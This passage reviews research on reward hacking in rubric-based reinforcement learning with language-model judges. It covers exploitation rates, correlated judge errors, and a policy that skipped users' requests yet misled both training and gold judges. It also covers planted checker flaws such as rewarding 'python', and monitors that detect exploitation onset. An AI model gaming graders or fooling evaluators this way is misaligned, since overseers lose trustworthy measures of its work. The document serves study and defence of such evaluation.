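Mahmoud and colleagues ran the experiment in medicine and in science, each time with a weak and a strong training judge. To choose the judges, they had several candidates grade answers from the untrained policy and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed on 92% in both fields. The weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. Mahmoud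 and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they are shares of all criteria, not just the unmet ones.

These errors exist before training starts. To find out what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts at one checkpoint after rejecting them at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

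exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Here is an invented example with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, this checkpoint | Panel judges who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| C | 3 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
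| D | 4 | met | met | 0 of 3 |

Criteria A, B and C are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. C is the only one that the whole panel rejects, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If a majority of the panel were enough to reject a criterion, B would count too and the rate would be 50%. The training judge is wrong about D at both checkpoints, which inflates the reward, but D doesn't count toward the rate because its credit is not new.

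Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to the smallest policy.

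The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. If 100 units of weight are newly credited between two checkpoints early in training, 39 of them wrongly, the rate is 39%. If genuine new credit later falls from 61 units to 21 because the policy has learned most of what it can, while wrong credit stays at 39, the rate rises to 39/60, or 65%. Some wrong credit would appear even if the policy didn't change, because a judge may grade a borderline criterion inconsistently. Interpreting the rate therefore requires checking the scores as well.

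In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 by the end, while the training judge's score kept rising. By the panel's scores, the policy was still much better at the end than at the start.

Results on HealthBench were similar. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the medical policies every 50 steps on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they report work out to 19%. They trained each configuration only once, so part of this small decline could be due to chance.

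They also asked GPT-5.4 to explain each case in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, such as one of two conditions. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

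Because running a panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't need one. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the average log-probability per token that the policy gave these answers without the rubric and with it. The difference approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that the medical run reached without the rubric.

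### How good a standard the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages separate accuracy scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't do well just by giving the more common verdict.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
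| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous rejection counts as "not met" | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel is clearly closer to the experts than the weak training judge, which supports the finding that the weak judge gave a lot of undeserved credit. But the strong training judge agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so these results give little reason to side with the panel when it rejects 15% to 21% of that judge's new medical credits. The panel can show that one training judge is worse than another, but it can't measure how much exploitation remains under a judge as good as itself.

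Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because one dissenting judge keeps a criterion out of the count. This holds only if the three judges seldom make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language tasks with 100 human annotations per item, and found that their votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), unanimous agreement among ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and shared errors persisted across model families. The macro-F1 scores fit this pattern, since the unanimous panel did no better than its individual members.

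Two judges of very different quality can agree on easy criteria, but the exploitation rate depends on the criteria they dispute. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85% (guessing scores 50%). Mahmoud's comparison is also limited because its experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies. It therefore doesn't show how well the panel grades the kind of answer that training produced.

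### Errors by the judge and faults in the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Comparing two judges on the same rubric cannot reveal this, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel judge the same answers without the rubric.

The panel of three models compared final answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with those from the base model, the policy before training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric but the base model without it. Errors by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the panel also preferred the trained model when it used the rubric.

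On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had grown to nearly three times their original length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead.

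The prompt for the judges without a rubric still instructed them to rate conciseness and factual accuracy, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the same things the rubrics had failed to penalize, so the reversal depends partly on how the experimenters worded the prompt.

The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew only 1.7 times longer. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller drop with HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors, but the rubrics can't explain it because the judges who gave the rating never saw them and the policy never trained on them.

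Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. More than half of the fall therefore seems to have come from the weak judge's errors. Because the rating still fell with the strong judge, Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge doesn't fix a faulty rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) made the same distinction by keeping one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and changing the criteria. After rubric training, a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score on criteria specific to each prompt rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for the same kind of consultation fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. When given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters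 and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury its advice to seek care.

The experimenters trace much of this fall to the weighted sum, which lets a policy offset a missing essential with several easy extras, as in the pregnancy example. They kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, giving credit for a group only when the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria then ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. The way a rubric adds up its criteria can therefore be a flaw, even when no criteria are missing.

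Their results also show how much a verdict without a rubric can depend on the judge. In science, among the pairs for which each judge gave a consistent winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of such pairs. In creative and other writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model. Mahmoud's medical result is better supported than a single judge's preference, because each of the three panel members separately preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

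### Two judges every 20 steps

Yang and colleagues tracked the scores more closely, grading the policy's answers to a fixed set of test prompts every 20 training steps with both GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge. In medicine, they used the 1,000 prompts in the hard subset of HealthBench, none of which the policy had trained on. In science, they used 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions with rubrics, after removing those that also appeared in the training data.

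In medicine, an 8-billion-parameter policy at first improved according to both judges. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. Gao and colleagues had found the same overoptimization curve with reward models. In science, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600, while the policy earned 95% to 98% of the available reward on its training prompts.

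Policies with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters followed the same pattern in both subjects. Each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy scores, so a small drop afterwards is likely even if quality is constant. The drops of 16 points or more in science are too large for noise to explain, but the 8-billion-parameter policy's drop of about 3 points in medicine is less clearly a real decline.

Yang and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts on each criterion for the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical answers at step 600. They left out criteria that deduct points, which helps explain why the approval rates are higher than the overall scores. The training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the gold judge 48.7%. The training judge alone accepted 41.5% of all the criteria compared, and the gold judge alone accepted 2.5%. By the first identity in the opening section, the difference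 between these two shares equals the 39-point difference between the approval rates. Very little of the disagreement cancelled out because nearly all of it ran in one direction. The 41.5% is not comparable with Mahmoud's 65%, which is a share of newly credited criteria only.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. At best, this raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science.

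### Whether a biased gold judge could produce the decline

The gold judge makes mistakes too. Yang and colleagues respond that they interpret only how the curves diverge, not the size of the gap. They argue that a fixed bias in the judge shifts its whole curve by a constant, so it can't make that curve fall while the proxy's curve rises.

If a judge's score is true quality plus a bias plus random noise, a bias that is the same at steps 240 and 600 cancels out of the change in the gold score, as in the calculation by Chang and colleagues. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deliberately adds biases to judges, models scores this way.

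Verdicts of "met" and "not met" don't quite behave this way, because a judge can wrongly accept only unmet criteria and wrongly reject only met ones. Let q be the share of criteria that the answers really meet, a the gold judge's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The share it accepts is:

accepted share = a(1 − q) + (1 − b)q = a + (1 − a − b)q

When a and b are fixed, this is a straight line in q. Its slope is less than 1, so the judge's errors flatten the curve as well as shifting it. The slope is positive as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, which is true of any judge better than chance. A fall in the gold score therefore means a larger fall in quality. If both error rates were 10%, the slope would be 0.8, and the measured fall of 21.5 points in science would correspond to a real fall of about 27. Yang and colleagues' conclusion still holds, although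 their description of a constant shift is not exact for this kind of score.

The argument assumes that a and b stay the same while the policy changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a gold judge whose errors depend on what the policy writes. How much this matters depends on how far the error rates would have to change to produce the observed declines. If both rates were again 10% at the peak, the gold judge would have accepted 67.5% of criteria in science when the answers really met about 72%. For the accepted share to fall to 46% with no change in the answers' quality, the false negative rate would have to rise from 10% to about 40%. In medicine, the false positive rate would only have to fall from 10% to about 6% to produce a drop of 3 points. (HealthBench's weights and penalties make the medical figure approximate.) A slightly stricter gold judge could thus explain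 the medical decline, but to explain the scientific one, it would have to miss a great deal of good content.

A judge's error rate sometimes changes a lot during training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of answers to held-out mathematics problems that one training judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, with no matching gain in the answers' accuracy. The policy was being trained against that judge. A gold judge isn't used as a training target, but it still has to score the answers that such training produces.

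A rising rate of disagreement between two judges is weaker evidence that their error rates have changed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the untrained policy's answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also failed the answers on far more criteria after training, roughly 74% instead of 46%, which left more room for such disagreements. Among the criteria DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, the share that the other judge passed rose only from about 54% to about 65%.

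Training could most obviously affect a gold judge's scores by making answers longer. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on a rubric, even when the same judge scored answers to the same question. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to a question scored higher, but attributes this to the answers meeting more criteria. Models whose answers were 2.3 times as long as others' got almost the same average score (0.868 compared with 0.875). If gold judges favour length, their scores for answers from late in training are too high, and the real decline in quality is steeper than the measured one.

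The criterion-by-criterion comparison can't settle whether the gold judge's errors changed, because it treats that judge's verdicts as correct. The answers are better evidence. Late in training, Yang and colleagues' policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. These answers probably are worse than earlier ones. A direct test would have experts grade answers from the peak and the end of training, and use their grades to compare the gold judge's error rates at the two points. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues report such a test.

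Interpreting a rising gold score as real improvement requires the same assumption, because the policy may have learned to write answers that mislead both judges. Both judges' scores would then rise together without revealing the problem, as happened with some of the policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

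## When the gold-standard judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* applies Gao and colleagues' design to judges. Its gold-standard judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored responses to prompts in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

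Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They were trained to imitate both the gold judge's written reasoning and its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, though this mainly reduced malformed output. Because reasoning takes a lot of compute, these judges had at most 8 billion parameters.

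The three policies were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and two Qwen models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps and never received a score from the gold judge.

### High scores from both judges

Training with the non-reasoning judges produced the usual divergence. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. With the largest judge, KL penalties of four different strengths didn't help, and neither did giving that judge rubrics the gold judge had written for each prompt.

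With the reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The smallest reasoning judge still produced a decline, though a milder one.) Anyone who had only the two sets of scores would have concluded that a reasoning judge makes training safe.

The experimenters then read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same approach throughout. The responses didn't do what the user had asked, but they misled the judge into giving a high score. When one user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, the policy didn't write the essay, but the gold judge still gave its response 9 out of 9.

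In preliminary runs, the experimenters had seen responses crafted to win a high score, so they had already instructed the gold judge to look for such responses and treat them as very poor. They rewrote the instructions several times to target the new kind, but the judge still missed it.

A different judge, GPT-4.1, made the same mistake on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where it compared each response with a baseline model's response to the same prompt. On the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the 28 models the experimenters list for comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation scored 36.4%.

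On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include mathematics and software problems, the policy scored 39.1% against a stronger baseline, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But technical prompts don't reliably prevent the judge from being fooled. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by misleading GPT-4.1. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge.

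### Agreement before training

Before training any policies, the experimenters measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
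| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoned but learned only from scores | 85.1 | Diverged from the training judge's scores |
| 8 billion, reasoned but learned only from scores | 86.0 | Diverged from the training judge's scores |

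The judge with the highest agreement produced the usual decline, while one that agreed less produced the highest gold scores. Agreement on a fixed set therefore failed to predict which judges would lead to high gold scores, let alone good responses. The set contained responses that other models had written before the policies were trained, and the trained policies wrote quite different ones.

In the table, policies fooled the gold judge only when their training judge had imitated its reasoning, which may help explain why it was fooled. The experimenters conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning matters. Another explanation is that the small judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to mislead one could also mislead the other. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in training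 the judges.

### Why the errors must be independent

Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of a response plus that judge's own error:

proxy score = quality + proxy error

gold score = quality + gold error

proxy score − gold score = proxy error − gold error

The gap between the two judges' scores is the difference between their errors, because the output's true quality cancels out. A gap of zero means only that the two errors are equal, which happens when both judges are right and also when both are fooled to the same extent.

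Training on the proxy favours responses with large proxy errors. What this does to the gold score depends on the correlation between the errors, ρ. If the errors are jointly normal with the same spread, selecting responses that raise the average proxy error by some amount raises the average gold error by ρ times that amount. Say that quality doesn't change and the proxy score rises by 4 points through error alone:

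| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Rise in gold score | Rise in gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

If the gold judge's errors are independent of the proxy's, the gold score correctly doesn't change. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the experimenter would report a 2-point improvement that never happened. A gold judge can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as they are unrelated to the mistakes that training rewards. Close agreement between proxy and gold scores is evidence of quality only under that condition.

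Measuring ρ on ordinary responses doesn't settle whether the condition holds, because two judges may make mostly unrelated mistakes on ordinary text and still both give top marks to some unusual kind of response. Training can lead a policy to that kind of response, and a single shared weakness is enough for this to happen. A low correlation on ordinary text is therefore only weak reassurance, although a high one is a warning.

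### How often judges share errors

The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on how strongly its judges' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculates it with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the judges provide k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) effective votes. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they provided 9/4.13, or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

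The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

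Some of these items are ambiguous, so "wrong" may be too strong for disagreeing with the majority. But on the items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges still had only 2.7 effective votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

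A stronger gold judge makes fewer errors, but other strong judges may be more likely to share the ones that remain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known better answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes about as informative as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, across hundreds of models, that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were generally accurate.

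These measurements all use fixed sets of items, with no policy trained against the judges. They show how often judges share ordinary mistakes, which may be quite different from how often a policy in training learns to exploit a weakness the judges share.

### A second judge on fresh responses

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried a small version of the cross-check in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to follow complicated instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the training judge and expert-written rubrics. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039 (p = 0.032). When GPT-5.4-mini graded the policy before and after training, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant (p = 0.243).

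Rao and Callison-Burch generated new responses for the second judge, so the comparison changes both the judge and the responses and can't isolate the judge's effect. For this reason, they warn against concluding that about 40% of the original gain was specific to Gemini's scoring.

Another reason to expect a smaller gain the second time is that they had picked the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints on those 81 prompts, so luck probably helped the chosen one. New responses would remove some of that luck even if Gemini graded them again. The difference of 0.016 between the two gains is also small compared with the noise, since the gains have standard errors of about 0.017 and 0.020, calculated from the reported effect sizes. Yang and colleagues avoided the first problem by having both judges grade the same responses.

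### Comparing the safeguards

Using a gold judge from another model family is the easiest precaution, and sometimes it helps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's own family also detected the medical policy's decline on physicians' criteria, though it measured a smaller loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. But the Meta and Yale experimenters used a gold judge from a different family than their training judges, and the policy fooled it anyway. GPT-4.1's mistake on the benchmark is weaker evidence about judges from other families, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

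A weaker judge may be a better source of independent errors than a second strong one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges. Their different error rates partly explain this. If one judge errs on 11% of items and another on 34%, as these groups did on average, their correlation can't exceed about 0.5, because the weaker judge makes so many mistakes that the stronger one avoids. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%). More sophisticated ways of combining votes don't solve the problem of correlated errors. The methods that gave stable results in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* closed at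 most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested them inside reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judging responses without a rubric exposed what the rubrics had left out, but this method can't be expected to expose responses that mislead the judge itself. The main gold judge in the Meta and Yale experiment had no prompt-specific rubric, only general rules about following instructions, helpfulness and accuracy.

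Outside benchmarks differ in how independent they are. Arena-Hard-V2 had new prompts, a new judge and a different grading method, but the policy still did well because the benchmark also relied on a language model's opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a more independent test with IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding certain punctuation. Their policy did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.28). A policy can't raise its IFEval score by misleading a language model, but IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check.

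Reading samples revealed the problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and it takes little work. If 3% of a policy's responses have a certain flaw, someone who reads 100 random responses has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The samples need to come from the checkpoint the developer plans to use, since responses from the first few hundred steps may look quite different from later ones. A sudden jump in the gold score, like the one after step 700, is a good reason to read more.

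A reader notices at once that an essay is missing, but could easily overlook a wrong dose in a medical answer or a subtle bug in a program. Someone who reads 100 responses will catch flaws like these only as reliably as they can check each response.

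## Planting a known flaw in the evaluator

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by deliberately adding a flaw to the evaluator. They then know what exploiting it looks like and how much reward it earns, so they can measure the resulting gap exactly and tell when it began.

### A bonus for one feature

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a training environment for this purpose. Two judges read every output. One applies the rubric and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other only looks for a chosen feature, and if it finds one, the policy gets a bonus of α:

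proxy score = clean score + α·b, where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not

Averaging over all the outputs at one training step gives the gap:

average proxy score − average clean score = α × (share of outputs with the feature)

The main runs used α = 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in 20% of outputs. If the rubric judge misjudges an output, the mistake is in both scores and cancels out of the gap.

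The four features were certain words, a warm closing tone, a fixed format and self-praise, such as a closing note that the response meets the user's needs. The experimenters trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instructions with detailed constraints). Each run rewarded one feature on one dataset, which made eight settings.

### Dating the onset

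The experimenters combined two signals to decide when exploitation began. One was the gap between the average scores. The other was the share of high-scoring outputs (those with a proxy score of at least 0.99) in which a text-matching rule found the feature. They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The reported onset is the step that the 12 threshold pairs produced most often.

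The two signals are less independent than they look, because the bonus alone makes the feature more common among high-scoring outputs. An output with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range of the 12 dates | Odds ratio (explained below) |
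|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. The experimenters suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in the time available.

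The onset is sharp in most runs, but its dates for the format feature on VerInstruct span 142 steps. That feature also spread unusually slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This is probably because the format was hard for the policy to produce. When the experimenters asked the untrained model for each of the four features, it produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three.

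Knowing when exploitation began makes it possible to test methods of detecting it. The experimenters built an agent that had access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It dated five of the six onsets to within 16 steps and placed the sixth inside the 142-step range. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs at each of 16 steps, missed three of the six. The test used only runs with exploitation, so it didn't measure how often either method raises false alarms.

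### Features that accompany success

To explain why some onsets came hundreds of steps later than others, the experimenters looked at whether each feature tended to accompany good work early in training. They used outputs from the first 60 steps, before any onset, and counted an output as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio is:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successful outputs) / (odds of the feature among unsuccessful outputs)

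Suppose 20 of 100 successful outputs and 50 of 150 unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 20 to 80 (0.25) among the successes and 50 to 100 (0.5) among the failures. The odds ratio is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so self-praise is associated with failure. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

In both datasets, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. The proposed explanation is that rewarding good outputs is enough to make a feature more common if it often appears in them, while the clean score works against the bonus for features that appear mostly in poor outputs.

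This explanation is plausible, but six runs are weak evidence for it. Both of the very low ratios and both of the latest onsets came from self-praise, so some other property of self-praise might explain the late onsets. The experimenters report that the relationship also held when they changed α, but their figures only partly support this. With α = 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 compared with 0.79), yet its onset was much later (step 316 compared with 133). The same reversal occurred with α = 1.0. The experimenters explain the two settings without exploitation by how common the feature is, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

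### Falls that a general benchmark missed

Exploiting the bonus made the policies worse at the tasks they had trained on. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the VerInstruct policy scored 33.3 after training on the clean score alone. With a bonus for words or format, it scored 27.3, and with a bonus for self-praise, 23.7, all below the starting model's 31.7. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies with a bonus for words or tone reached 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of that gain. The self-praise policy fell to 36.1.

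Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, hardly showed the problem. The VerInstruct self-praise policy fell the most on IFBench, but on Arena-Hard it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training and 10.3 at the start. The experimenters suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features that the planted bonus rewarded. This would fit the Meta and Yale experiment, in which a policy misled the judge on a later version of the same benchmark.

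### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

CHERRL still relies on a judge for the clean score. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided this by using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the exact answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model for 500 steps. In each run, they planted a different error in the checker that gave the reward. They then tested the policies on 500 new problems with an exact checker:

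| Error planted in the training checker | Qwen3 accuracy | OLMo3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

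Before training, the two models got 20.6% and 16.2% of problems right.

Random errors did little damage because the policy couldn't learn to cause them. If a checker accepts every correct answer and a random half of wrong ones, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.5 on average. No type of wrong answer does better than another, so the policy can increase its reward only by being right more often. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that in an idealized version of GRPO with random errors, accuracy eventually reaches 100% as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The error rates affect only how long this takes.

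OLMo3 ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, possibly because real training stops long before a slowed model can catch up. Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model that collapsed when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although the idealized theory predicts only slower learning. Tolerance of random errors therefore depends on the model and the training setup.

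The "python" error was so harmful because the policy wrote Python-like code and made up its output, rather than adding the word to a normal solution. "Certainly" usually introduced an ordinary, correct solution, so rewarding it didn't encourage bad arithmetic. But once nearly every output contained "certainly", all the answers to a problem earned the same reward, and training had no basis for preferring correct ones. Using the exact checker on every tenth step mostly fixed this, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

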